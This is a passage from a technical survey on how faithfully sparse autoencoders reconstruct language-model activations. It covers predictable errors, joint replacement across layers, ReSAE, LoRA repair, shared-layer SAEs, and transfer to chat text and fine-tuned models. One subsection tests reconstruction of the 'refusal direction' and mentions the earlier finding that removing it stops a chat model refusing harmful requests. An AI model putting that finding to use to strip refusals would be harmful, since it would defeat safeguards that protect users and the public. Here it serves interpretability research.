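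Lee and Heimersheim also stretched each SAE's error to different lengths at layer 6. KL divergence typically stayed low at short lengths, then rose roughly linearly. The quadratic approximation doesn't fit that whole curve, so errors that extend past the flat part may do much more damage than errors that stay within it. Errors from sparser ordinary SAEs also did more damage than errors of the same length from less sparse ones. If this holds in Llama, cutting an SAE from 192 latents to 64 could make its errors larger and more damaging for their size.

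The error directions of end-to-end SAEs, by contrast, had little effect up to a length of about 50, where the damage rose steeply. The average distance between two real activations at that layer is about 82, so these SAEs can make large errors before doing much damage.

### How predictable the errors are

Engels and colleagues found that SAE errors can be predicted from the activation, which suggests that they are not mostly noise. They trained linear probes to predict the squared length of the error from the activation, using Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs with about 50 active latents. They used only tokens after position 200 to avoid the easy ones near the start of a text.

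The probes explain little of the variation in error size in the first few layers. Their $R^2$, the share of variance explained, then rises quickly to between 0.8 and 0.95, dips slightly in the middle-to-late layers and falls steeply in the last few. In the earliest layers of Gemma 2 9B, token identity predicts the error size better than the activation does, which fits other evidence that these layers mostly process each token separately. In later layers, token identity is a much worse predictor than the full activation, so the size of the SAE's error there depends on context.

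Engels and colleagues found that wide and narrow SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B reconstruct mostly the same tokens poorly, so an average score can hide contexts that remain hard at every width. The error vector is less predictable than its length. A linear map from the activation explains between 15% and 72% of the vector, depending on the SAE.

Engels and colleagues call the part of an SAE's reconstruction error that is not linearly predictable nonlinear error. At a fixed L0 in the middle layers, it stays roughly constant as the SAEs get wider, while the linearly predictable part shrinks. They suggest that the linear part consists largely of features the SAE has not yet learned, and that the nonlinear part comes mostly from mistakes the SAE introduces. A more powerful encoder, which searched for the best latents at each token, lowered total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost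 unchanged. If they are right, widening an SAE would eventually stop helping at a layer where nonlinear error is large.

When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction at layer 20, the loss recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part, with perhaps slightly more benefit from the linear one. Within that layer, then, the size of an error is a fair guide to how much it raises the loss, whichever part it belongs to. They ran this test at only one layer, so it doesn't show how the effect of an equally large error changes with depth.

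## Replacing several layers at once

Testing the SAEs in a 26-layer model one at a time gives 26 scores, each measured with no SAE at the other 25 layers. But in circuit analysis, tracing how a latent at layer 5 affects one at layer 12 relies on the reconstructions at both layers at once. Single-layer tests can't show whether SAEs that do little damage separately also do little damage together. Testing this requires joint replacement, which means splicing SAEs into several layers in the same forward pass.

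### The interaction between layers

Let $\Delta(A)$ be the delta loss from splicing an SAE into layer $A$ alone, and $\Delta(A,B)$ the delta loss from splicing SAEs into layers $A$ and $B$ together. The interaction between the two layers is

$$I(A,B) = \Delta(A,B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B).$$

If the interaction is zero, replacing both layers does as much damage as the sum of replacing each one alone. If it is positive, the damage is greater than that sum, and if it is negative, smaller. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) extend the measure to any set of layers by subtracting the sum of the single-layer damage from the joint damage, and call the result overinteraction.

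Suppose a model has 26 layers and each layer's SAE has a delta loss of 0.05 nats. Each SAE looks good alone, since the model with it spliced in gives the correct next token 95% of the probability that the clean model does (in geometric mean). If the SAEs don't interact and the increases in loss simply add, splicing in all 26 raises the loss by 1.3 nats and lowers that figure to 27%. SAEs that are good individually can therefore together be a poor substitute for the model, even without interaction.

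The costs may not add, and the quadratic approximation from the previous section shows how far they could depart from the sum. Let layer $A$ come before layer $B$. A splice at $A$ leaves an error that reaches $B$ as some vector $u$, and a splice at $B$ adds an error $e$. If the SAE at $B$ makes the same error whether or not the earlier splice has altered its input, the total error at $B$ is $u + e$, and

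$$\Delta(A,B) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u+e)^{\top} F (u+e)\big] = \Delta(A) + \Delta(B) + \mathbb{E}\big[u^{\top} F e\big],$$

where $F$ is the model's sensitivity at layer $B$. The last term is the interaction. It is zero if the two errors are unrelated, and it can't exceed $2\sqrt{\Delta(A)\,\Delta(B)}$ in either direction. Two SAEs that cost 0.05 nats each could therefore cost anything from 0 to 0.2 nats together. With 26 such SAEs, errors that all pushed the output the same way would cost $26^2 \times 0.05 = 33.8$ nats. The approximation breaks down long before that point, but it shows that a small delta loss at every layer sets no useful limit on the joint cost.

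Real SAEs do not make the same error on every input, so the overlap between two layers can make the joint loss increase smaller or larger than the sum of the separate increases. Much of the information in the residual stream at layer $B$ was already present at layer $A$, and both SAEs may have to encode it. Suppose both drop the same piece of information completely. The splice at $A$ removes it, so the SAE at $B$ has none of it left to drop, and the two splices together raise the loss no more than one alone. If each SAE instead shrinks that information by 10%, one splice leaves an error of 0.1, and two leave an error of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. The loss increase grows with the square of the error, so the joint increase is 1.8 times the sum of the separate increases. If all 26 layers shrank the information in this way and the model never restored it, the joint increase would be 3.4 times the sum.

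In a joint replacement, the SAE at $B$ also receives activations unlike the clean ones it was trained on, because an earlier SAE has altered them. Its encoder may then activate the wrong latents, as it might on an unfamiliar kind of text. Single-layer tests can't detect this problem because they always feed the SAE the model's own activations.

### Joint replacement in Llama-3.1-8B

Replacing several layers at once can ruin a model's predictions. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) spliced up to 15 Llama Scope SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B at once, spacing the layers as far apart as possible. Each SAE has 131,072 latents with 50 active. The model's loss is 3.55 nats with three SAEs (layers 10, 20 and 30) and almost 10 nats with five (layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30). A loss of almost 10 nats is worse than that of a model that ignores the context and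 predicts each token by its overall frequency.

With seven SAEs, at every fourth layer from 4 to 28, the loss is 7.83 nats, lower than with five. The damage must therefore depend on which layers the SAEs occupy, not only on how many there are. The SAE at layer 30 can't explain the higher loss by itself, because it is also in the set of three. The SAE at layer 6 or 18 might be very poor, or the five might interact badly. Single-layer losses would distinguish these explanations, but the experiment tested a single SAE only at layer 16, so the interaction can't be calculated.

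Chen and colleagues then tried to repair the model instead of the SAEs. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a product of two thin matrices to each of the model's weight matrices and trains only those additions. The SAEs and the original weights stay fixed, and training minimises the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the adapted model with all the SAEs in place. After 15 million tokens, a small fraction of what SAE training usually takes, the loss looks very different:

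| SAEs spliced in | Loss before LoRA | Loss after LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.55 nats | 2.45 nats |
| 7 | 7.83 nats | 2.78 nats |

The repaired model with three SAEs has a lower loss than the unrepaired model with one. A small change to the weights can't restore information that the SAEs have erased, so either much of the information the model needed survived all seven splices, or the adapted layers learned to write it in a form the SAEs preserve. In both cases, a large part of the original damage came from a mismatch between the SAEs and the layers around them. A related experiment with one SAE in Gemma 2 2B supports this. Adapting only the layer right after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement that Chen and colleagues got from adapting all the later layers.

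However, the repair changes the model that the SAEs explain. Someone who traces a computation through the adapted model must argue separately that the original works the same way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability research usually studies a frozen model and that changing it may be unacceptable for some purposes. They haven't shown that the repair leads to more faithful accounts of how the model produces particular behaviour.

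### ReSAE

Poduval and colleagues leave the model alone and change what each SAE has to learn. Their residualised SAEs, or ReSAEs, start from the overlap between layers. If most of the activation at layer 12 is predictable from layer 6, an SAE at layer 12 spends much of its capacity encoding information that the SAE at layer 6 has already encoded. A ReSAE encodes only what is new. The method works on a chosen set of layers, in four steps:

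1. For each consecutive pair of chosen layers, fit a linear map plus a constant that predicts the later activation from the earlier one, $h^{(12)} \approx A\,h^{(6)} + c$. Poduval and colleagues use 500,000 tokens for this.
2. Subtract the prediction. The remainder, $r = h^{(12)} - (A\,h^{(6)} + c)$, is the part of layer 12 that layer 6 does not linearly predict.
3. Rescale the remainders so that layers with large activations don't dominate, and train a separate SAE on each. The first layer in the set has no predecessor, so its SAE learns the ordinary activation minus its mean.
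4. To rebuild an activation, apply the linear map to the reconstruction of the previous chosen layer and add the SAE's reconstruction of the remainder.

Poduval and colleagues compared ReSAEs with ordinary SAEs at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B and at three sets of layers in Gemma 2 9B. They gave both kinds 65,536 latents and trained them on 500 million tokens of the Pile. In Pythia they varied the number of active latents per layer, $k$, from 40 to 320.

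ReSAE reconstructions explain between 78% and 86% of the variance in Pythia's activations, depending on $k$, while those of ordinary SAEs explain between 82% and 90%. But the decoder directions of ReSAEs overlap less. With 80 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour is 0.189 for ReSAEs and 0.222 for ordinary SAEs.

Poduval and colleagues measured the loss after joint replacement in two ways. In a *sequential* replacement, each SAE receives the activation as altered by the earlier splices. In a *teacher-forced* replacement, each SAE receives the clean activation from an untouched run. In Pythia, ReSAEs have the lowest teacher-forced loss at every $k$, the number of active latents. At $k = 320$, their loss is 2.398 nats, compared with 2.260 for the clean model. In the sequential test, ordinary SAEs have lower loss than ReSAEs at the smallest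 values of $k$, but higher loss at 160 and 320.

So at small $k$, the method that tests better on clean activations does more damage when the SAEs run together.

The teacher-forced test is also less of a joint test than it appears. A splice overwrites the residual stream at every position, so the output depends only on the vectors written at the last chosen layer. If those vectors come entirely from clean activations, the earlier splices have no effect. For ordinary SAEs in Pythia, the teacher-forced loss with four layers replaced should therefore equal the loss from splicing at layer 18 alone. A ReSAE's reconstruction of layer 18 also draws on the reconstructions at layers 0, 6 and 12, which the linear maps carry forward, so with $k = 320$ it can use up to 1,280 latents where an ordinary SAE uses 320.

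That is a fair advantage in a description of all four layers, because both methods then use the same total number of latents. But the teacher-forced result doesn't show that ReSAEs describe layer 18 better at equal L0. ReSAEs had lower explained variance but also lower loss, which Poduval and colleagues interpret as a sign that ReSAEs preserve what the model uses. The additional latents may explain some of the lower loss, even though they didn't raise the explained variance to the level of ordinary SAEs.

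The Gemma results show that single-layer and joint tests can differ widely. The three layer sets run from layer 2 to layer 26 in steps of four, six or eight layers, with 160 latents active at each layer. Depending on the set, ReSAEs have a delta loss of 0.026 to 0.058 nats under teacher forcing and 0.743 to 1.093 nats in sequential replacement, which is at least twelve times as high. The sequential loss for ordinary SAEs is about twice that of ReSAEs, at 1.591 to 2.371 nats. Even at 0.743 nats, the spliced model gives the correct token less than half the probability that the clean model gives it.

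In Pythia, the overinteraction of ordinary SAEs is large and negative, especially at small $k$, so splicing all four layers together does much less damage than the total from splicing each one separately. For ReSAEs, overinteraction is much closer to zero once $k$ reaches 80, and Poduval and colleagues conclude that the damage from individual ReSAEs combines more predictably.

SAEs can have a negative interaction even when they work badly together, because once one splice has ruined the model's predictions, a second can do little further damage. Suppose four splices each raise the loss by 3 nats when tested separately. Their sum is 12 nats, but a model whose loss has already risen by 6 or 7 nats is close to guessing, so the joint increase is likely to be well below 12. SAEs that raise the loss a lot in single-layer tests can have a strongly negative interaction for this reason alone, and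 the interaction for ReSAEs might be closer to zero partly because they raise the loss less in those tests. The interaction is therefore hard to interpret without the joint and separate loss increases beside it.

ReSAEs also have mixed results on tests of individual latents. In Gemma, a probe that uses a single latent classifies 84.0% of text correctly with ReSAEs and 78.6% with ordinary SAEs. But in Pythia, ordinary SAEs usually do better on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether ablating latents can remove an irrelevant attribute from a classifier without harming the useful signal. When Poduval and colleagues ablated latents at all four layers, with $k = 160$, ordinary SAEs scored −0.013 and ReSAEs −0.124. ReSAE latents overlap less between layers, so ablating them at every layer may destroy more information, because latents at other layers don't duplicate what is removed.

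### How much carries over between layers

ReSAE relies on later activations being largely predictable from earlier ones. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) measures how little a single layer changes by skipping it, replacing the activation after the layer with the activation before it. Averaged over the layers of eight models with between 124 million and about 2.6 billion parameters, skipping a layer gives a KL divergence from the original output of 0.208. Splicing ordinary SAEs into one layer at a time gives an average of 0.089, about 43% as much.

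If activations at adjacent layers are so similar, one SAE might serve several layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik et al., 2024) trains a single TopK SAE on the residual stream at every layer of a model, treating each layer's activation as a separate training example. In three small Pythia models, this SAE performs about as well at each layer as an SAE trained only on that layer. Single-layer SAEs do best on the layer they were trained on, and in Pythia-410M, FVU changes sharply between SAEs trained on layer 4 and those trained on layer 5.

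Because all the layers share one set of latents, Lawson and colleagues could check whether a latent that switches on at one layer stays on at later ones. For each latent $j$ and token $t$, they spread the latent's activation over the layers as a probability distribution,

$$P(L = \ell \mid t, j) = \frac{f_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} f_j(x_{t,\ell'})},$$

and measured its variance. A variance of zero means that the latent is active at only one layer.

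Over 10 million tokens, most latents are active at many layers. The variance in the layer where a typical latent is active is 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents pooled together. For a single token, however, it is only about 1% to 10% of that latent's variance over many tokens. The same latent may be active at layer 4 for one word and layer 9 for another, but it seldom stays active from layer 4 to layer 9 for the same word. Lawson and colleagues had expected latents to stay active across layers. The result hardly changed when they first passed the activations through a tuned lens, a learned map that translates each layer's activations into the last layer's terms.

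The residual stream carries information forward, but the latents that represent it change from layer to layer. These findings therefore complicate the idea that SAEs at two layers encode the same information twice. If the change is linear, ReSAE's linear maps can account for it in a way that a single fixed set of decoder directions can't.

Group-SAE is a compromise between training one SAE per layer and one for the whole model. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) measured the angle between activations at every pair of layers in three Pythia models, grouped layers with small angles between them, and trained one SAE for each group. They left out the last layer because its reconstruction errors follow a different pattern. They set a limit on the average of the largest angle in each group, which gave six groups for Pythia-160M, nine for Pythia-410M and six for Pythia-1B. This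 reduced compute by 42% to 54%, while FVU rose by about 0.015 and the loss after splicing rose by about a further 0.6% of the clean loss.

Sharing works less well over a whole model. Reconstruction and delta loss were worst when Ghilardi and colleagues used one SAE for all the layers. This seems to conflict with the results of Lawson and colleagues, but the two groups trained their SAEs differently. Lawson and colleagues trained on the activations of every layer for each of a billion tokens, while Ghilardi and colleagues used the activation of one randomly chosen layer per token, so their single SAE was trained on far fewer activations from each layer.

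Crosscoders describe several layers with one set of latents per token. Each latent reads from those layers and has a separate decoder direction for each, so it can represent a feature that persists across layers while its direction changes. It might also capture a feature that the model builds from pieces at different layers. Lawson and colleagues considered a similar design, in which one SAE encodes the concatenated activations of all layers, but rejected it because it would no longer show at which layer a latent is active.

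They also point out that the activations at every layer must be computed before the SAE can encode any of them. This makes joint replacement awkward, because a crosscoder that reads layers 1 to 20 can't supply a reconstruction at layer 5 in an ordinary forward pass, when layer 20 hasn't run yet. An experimenter can take the activations from an earlier clean run, but in this teacher-forced replacement, only the last layer written affects the output.

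Neither the multi-layer SAE nor Group-SAE has a published joint test. Lawson and colleagues and Ghilardi and colleagues replaced one layer at a time, so their work shows how much neighbouring layers have in common but not how shared latents affect the interaction between replacements. If one SAE is used for six layers, it may lose the same information at each, in which case replacements after the first would do little further harm to the model's performance. It may instead shrink that information at each layer, and the combined harm would then be greater than the sum of the harms from replacing each layer alone.

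### Training on the output or the next layer

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues suggested reducing information loss by training SAEs to minimise the change in the model's output and by using the dictionaries of adjacent layers during training. Later methods use both approaches.

End-to-end SAEs, which Braun, Taylor and colleagues introduced in 2024, are trained to minimize the KL divergence between the model's original output and its output with the SAE spliced in. Each training step takes a lot of compute because it runs the rest of the model forward and backward to find how the SAE's weights affect the output. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Chen and colleagues needed 243 hours to reach a loss of 2.57 nats with an end-to-end SAE and 12 hours with a TopK SAE plus LoRA. On Llama-3.2-1B, however, the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss than the TopK SAE plus LoRA.

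End-to-end training has a drawback for joint replacement. These SAEs don't have to reconstruct the activation closely, so Braun and colleagues were concerned that the model might reach its output through different computations. An SAE at a later layer, trained only on ordinary activations, would then have to encode unusual ones. SAEs with excellent delta losses when inserted one at a time could therefore have a poor delta loss when inserted together, unless they were also trained together.

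In a method called S2S, Kaneko and colleagues train each layer's transcoder to predict the latents of the next. Transcoders resemble SAEs but predict a later activation instead of rebuilding their own input. Here, each one predicts the residual stream after its layer. Kaneko and colleagues first train every transcoder with 64 active latents on the usual objective of predicting the next activation. They then reduce the number to 32 and work backwards from the end of the model. The last transcoder learns to match the model's output. Each earlier one learns to predict an activation that, when passed through the next transcoder's encoder, produces latents matching those from the real activation.

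They compared S2S with seven other methods, which they reimplemented in one codebase, by replacing the same activation in each case. Averaging their results over the eight models gives the following KL divergences, with one layer replaced at a time:

| Method | What training aims to match | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder, separate decoders | The activation at each layer | 0.097 |
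| Ordinary SAE | The activation at one layer | 0.089 |
| TopK SAE | The activation at one layer | 0.083 |
| Transcoder | The next layer's activation | 0.077 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The MLP outputs of this and later layers | 0.068 |
| Crosscoder | The activations of several layers | 0.062 |
| End-to-end SAE | The model's output | 0.052 |
| S2S | The next layer's latents, and the output at the end | 0.048 |

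In this comparison, methods that use several layers or the output during training preserve the output better than methods that treat each layer separately. The exception is the shared encoder, which does worst of all, so using the same encoder for every layer isn't enough to improve on separate training.

A control experiment on GPT-2 Large separates the effect of S2S's target from that of longer training. Kaneko and colleagues continued training from the same starting point for the same number of steps, using either the next layer's latents or its activation as the target. FVU was almost the same, at 0.142 with the latents and 0.137 with the activation, but KL divergence was about a third lower with the latents (0.046 versus 0.068). Learning to preserve the information the next layer's encoder uses reduced the damage to the model's output without improving the reconstruction.

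Kaneko and colleagues also inserted all the transcoders at once and measured perplexity and accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. S2S harmed both less than ordinary transcoders or the control trained for the same number of steps did. This is direct evidence that S2S helps when layers are replaced jointly. It doesn't show whether S2S would keep its narrow lead over end-to-end SAEs in joint replacement, because that comparison replaced only one layer at a time.

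### Error terms and replacement models

Researchers who analyse circuits often can't wait for SAEs that survive joint replacement. They can avoid the accumulated damage by keeping the part of each activation that the SAE misses. At every layer, they write

$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = x - \hat{x},$$

and include the error term $\varepsilon$ in the circuit as an extra component beside the latents. Chen and colleagues note that Marks, Rager and colleagues took this approach in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), and that it makes the circuits less interpretable.

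With the error terms included, the model's output exactly matches the original, however many layers are replaced. This follows from the definition of $\varepsilon$ and holds for any SAE, however bad, so it isn't evidence that the SAEs are good. For example, an SAE that always outputs zero has $\varepsilon = x$, so adding its error term restores the whole activation while the latents contribute nothing. Engels and colleagues also found that much of the error term is predictable from the activation, so a circuit can't safely ignore it as noise.

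It is more informative to measure how much of the effect on the output passes through the latents and how much through the error terms. Even a small share through the error terms can matter over many layers. If 90% of an effect passes through latents at each layer, and the shares multiply, then after ten layers only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, has passed through latents at every layer. The other 65% or so has passed through at least one error term, and the circuit doesn't explain what information the error terms carried.

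Interventions offer a better test. Suppose a researcher ablates a latent at layer $A$, which changes the activation at layer $B$ from $x$ to $x'$. If the error term at $B$ is held at its original value, the circuit predicts $\hat{x}' + \varepsilon$, while the real activation is $x' = \hat{x}' + \varepsilon'$, so the two differ by the change in the SAE's error, $\varepsilon' - \varepsilon$. If the prediction still matches the real model's response, that is evidence that the latents carry the effect of the ablation, because the error term was held fixed. If the researcher recalculates the error after the ablation, the match is again automatic.

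A replacement model substitutes learned components for part of the original model at many layers and runs the result as a model. Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work builds one from cross-layer transcoders. According to Kaneko and colleagues, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and has separate decoder directions for the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The predicted output of each MLP is the sum of the contributions from all latents at that layer and earlier ones. Since no latent writes to a layer before the one it reads, the replacement model can run its layers in the usual order, unlike a crosscoder that reads all the layers.

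Without error terms, agreement between a replacement model and the original tests joint fidelity, because each substitute has to work with inputs that earlier substitutes have altered. This test isn't directly comparable with joint replacement in the residual stream, because replacing the MLP outputs leaves the residual stream in place, and information can still pass from early layers to late ones without going through any latent. Once a researcher adds error terms to make the replacement model match the original on a particular prompt, agreement on that prompt is guaranteed, so only the replacement model's response to interventions can show whether the latents explain the computation.

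## Fidelity on text unlike the training text

In a joint replacement, an SAE receives activations that earlier SAEs have altered. Unfamiliar text can also produce activations unlike those in the training data, even with only one SAE spliced in. A good score on familiar text may therefore not hold on code, another language or conversation.

### Held-out text and text of another kind

Held-out text comes from the same source as the training text, but the SAE did not train on it. A good score on held-out text shows that the SAE has not merely memorised its training sample. That score is weak evidence of fidelity on out-of-distribution text, which differs in kind from the training text, such as Finnish for an SAE trained on English. When the model processes Finnish, it may represent things that it hardly ever represented on the SAE's training text.

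Most published fidelity scores, including most of those from Lieberum and colleagues, are measured on held-out text. So are the scores for the Qwen3 SAEs in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. The team chose instruction-tuned models because they are closer than base models to what people use in practice. But the SAEs were trained and tested on FineWeb-Edu, which consists of educational web pages, so the scores don't show how well the SAEs reconstruct a chat model's activations during a chat.

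Some tests fall between the two. *Aligned Training* trained SAEs on the Pile and tested them on OpenWebText, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used C4, a web corpus, to test Llama-3-8B SAEs trained on RedPajama. In both cases, the training and test collections contain a lot of ordinary English web text.

FVU divides an SAE's mean squared error by the variance of the activations, so it can differ between two kinds of text even when the error is the same. Suppose an SAE has a mean squared error of 10 on both web pages and arithmetic exercises. If the activations have a variance of 100 on the web pages and only 50 on the exercises, which are all alike, FVU is 0.10 on the web pages and 0.20 on the exercises.

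### Difficult text and unfamiliar text

Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope SAEs on several subsets of the Pile, a different dataset from the one used to train the SAEs. The SAEs had about 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B and 131,000 for Gemma 2 9B. Among these subsets, delta loss was lowest on DeepMind Mathematics, a set of generated exercises, and highest on Europarl, the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They suggest that the exercises are easy because they are so formulaic, and that Europarl is hard because the training text was mostly English.

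The first explanation is about how hard the text is for any SAE, and the second is about what this SAE was trained on. A score on one subset can't distinguish them. That requires training a second SAE on the new kind of text and testing both SAEs on it.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* has this design. It trains two L1 SAEs on the residual stream entering layer 13 of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model with 24 layers. One learned from the Pile and the other from LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both have 32,768 latents, 400 million training tokens and identical settings, and the experimenters put both datasets into the model's chat format. They then tested each SAE on each dataset:

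| Training text | Test text | L0 | Variance explained | Delta loss (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 | 96.2% |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 | 95.1% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 | 97.1% |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 | 93.7% |

Unfamiliar text raises delta loss more for the SAE trained on chat than for the SAE trained on the Pile. On chat text, the Pile SAE's delta loss is 0.11 nats higher than the chat SAE's. On the Pile, the chat SAE's delta loss is 0.34 nats higher than the Pile SAE's. Each SAE has a delta loss about 0.22 nats higher on the other dataset than on its own, but that gap also reflects a difference between the datasets, because the Pile SAE has a lower delta loss on the Pile than the chat SAE has on chat. As a result, the gap understates the effect of unfamiliar text on the chat SAE, and only about half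 of the Pile SAE's gap comes from unfamiliarity.

Both SAEs also activate more latents on unfamiliar text but still reconstruct it less well, so the fidelity gaps would probably be wider if L0 were the same on familiar and unfamiliar text. A TopK SAE always has the same number of active latents, so unfamiliar text could lower its fidelity but not raise its L0.

The differences are large, but the sample is small. Each score is an average over 20 texts of 2,048 tokens, and there is only one SAE per dataset. Chat text is also not always harder than the Pile. With SAEs trained on the base version of the same model, the chat SAE had a delta loss of 0.159 nats on chat, while the Pile SAE had 0.274 nats on the Pile.

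### From a base model to a chat model

Companies usually make a chat model by fine-tuning a base model, and most released SAEs were trained on activations from base models. Using one of these SAEs on a chat model changes both the model and the text from those used in training.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, tested the two changes separately. They used the Pile to train two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, one at layer 16 of Mistral-7B and one at the same layer of its chat version, Mistral-7B Instruct. They then spliced each SAE into the chat model and ran the model first on the Pile, then on about 50 instructions from the Alpaca dataset and the model's responses to them. For the instructions, they spliced the SAE in only at the user's tokens, and for the responses, only at the model's tokens.

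| Test text | SAE trained on | L0 | Variance explained | Delta loss (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | Chat model | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 | 99.0% |
| Pile | Base model | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 | 98.9% |
| Responses | Chat model | 168 | 54.4% | 0.30 | 97.7% |
| Responses | Base model | 190 | 49.7% | 0.33 | 97.4% |
| User prompts | Chat model | 95 | 62.6% | −0.08 | 100.9% |
| User prompts | Base model | 147 | 52.3% | 0.00 | 99.95% |

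Using the base model's SAE instead of the chat model's adds only 0.02 or 0.03 nats, both on the Pile and on the responses. Moving from the Pile to the responses adds more than 0.2 nats with either SAE. Kissane and colleagues correctly emphasise that the SAEs transfer between models, but in the same table neither SAE transfers nearly as well to a new kind of text. Loss recovered hides most of this difference because it falls by little more than one point, even though the chat model's SAE raises the model's loss on its own responses from 0.16 to 0.46 nats.

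Part of that increase may come from generating the responses with greedy sampling, which always takes the token the model considers most likely. An error in the activations can lower the probability of such a token more than it can raise it. But greedy sampling doesn't account for the 15-point drop in explained variance for the chat model's SAE, which occurs even though many more latents are active.

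Kissane and colleagues point out that the figures for user prompts are hard to interpret, because fine-tuning doesn't train a chat model to predict what users write. Lieberum and colleagues give the same explanation for their finding that splicing in a base model's SAE sometimes lowers the loss on user prompts. KL divergence would be a better measure, because it doesn't depend on the user's next word.

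For their own chat test, Lieberum and colleagues trained new SAEs at layers 9, 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They generated 1,024 responses to prompts from the data used to fine-tune Gemini 1.0 Ultra, sampling from the model's full distribution, and reconstructed the activations with both the base SAEs and the new ones. The base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the new SAEs did. The base SAEs' FVU was reasonable, but the gap between the two sets was wider in FVU than in delta loss. Rescaling the chat model's activations to the average length of the base model's did not help, so the difference in length does not fully explain the gap.

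Lieberum and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning mostly re-weights features that the base model already has, and adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token. A base SAE would miss the new features, which would raise its FVU but hardly change the loss, and this is consistent with the results. If they are right, a low delta loss is weak evidence that a base SAE captures the new features.

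The comparison is less demanding than it looks because the new SAEs were trained on the same pretraining documents as the base SAEs, wrapped in the chat format, rather than on real conversations. The Mistral results suggest that both kinds of SAE could handle conversations poorly, which would also make the gap between them small.

#### Where transfer fails

Both Mistral SAEs failed on activations of extreme norm from the other model. Kissane and colleagues excluded these activations from the scores above. They make up about 0.2% of activations in the Mistral models and occur mostly at the first token of a text and at newlines. Including them lowers the variance that the base SAE explains in the chat model on the Pile from 61% to 32%, and raises its L0 from 126 to 170. Training that SAE on the chat model's activations for another 5 million tokens brought the variance explained to 65%, close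 to the 69% of an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

SAEs did not transfer at all between the base and chat models of the first version of Gemma 2B. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the two models' weights. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also reports a significant loss of performance for Gemma-2b, but acceptable results for Mistral-7B. Lieberum and colleagues, however, found that base SAEs for Gemma 2 2B transfer well on FVU, so a model's size and developer don't reliably predict whether its SAEs will transfer. A researcher who plans to reuse an SAE has to test it on the specific fine-tuned model.

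### When an average misses a direction

Average fidelity can fall only moderately on new text while one important direction almost disappears from the reconstruction. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* tests this with the refusal direction. To find it, the experimenters took the average activation at the last position of harmful instructions and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[x] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[x].$$

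They then computed the same difference from the reconstructions,

$$\hat{r} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[\hat{x}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[\hat{x}],$$

and compared the two. Earlier work had found that removing this direction from a chat model's activations stops it refusing harmful requests, so it matters to the model's behaviour.

The SAE trained on chat reproduced $r$ much better than the one trained on the Pile. The experimenters also measured sparsity by fitting $r$ as a weighted sum of the decoder directions of the latents that differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single latent of the chat SAE. Yet the two SAEs differ by only six points of explained variance on chat text, and by about one point of loss recovered.

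The training text also mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on the *base* model's activations on chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* suggests that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for an SAE to devote one of its 32,000 latents to them. The paper leaves open whether a much wider SAE would solve this, and it covers only one small model, one layer and one SAE design.

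For an average score, a loss like this is easy to overlook. The refusal direction is one direction out of the 1,024 in this model's residual stream, and it presumably matters at only some positions. An SAE could lose it completely and still have an excellent FVU, on any text. A better test would report the error along the directions that a user cares about, next to the average:

$$\frac{\lVert r - \hat{r} \rVert^2}{\lVert r \rVert^2}.$$

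This requires knowing the direction in advance, so it can check for a known gap but can't discover an unknown one.

### Position and length

Reconstruction error also varies with token position within a text. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the error of residual-stream SAEs rises with position and gradually levels off. For attention SAEs, it is nearly flat after 100 tokens. For MLP SAEs, it peaks around the tenth token and then declines slightly. They suggest that attention draws on distant text, which takes a while to accumulate, while much of what MLPs process is short phrases. The results were similar at other layers, widths and levels of sparsity. Delta loss was too noisy to show a clear trend, although it also seemed slightly lower at the first few tokens.

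The SAEs were trained on all these positions, so the trend reflects difficulty more than unfamiliarity. A reader's comment on *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations* describes an SAE trained on 128-token passages of OpenWebText. With this SAE, the model's loss stayed quite low beyond the training length, up to about 200 tokens, but was substantially worse on LAMBADA and on a test built from children's books. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that a modest increase in length may do less harm than a change in the kind of text.

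Neither result is much evidence about fidelity on long documents or long chains of reasoning. The Gemma Scope tests use sequences of 1,024 tokens, and a curve that is levelling off at 1,024 tokens could still rise a good deal by 100,000.

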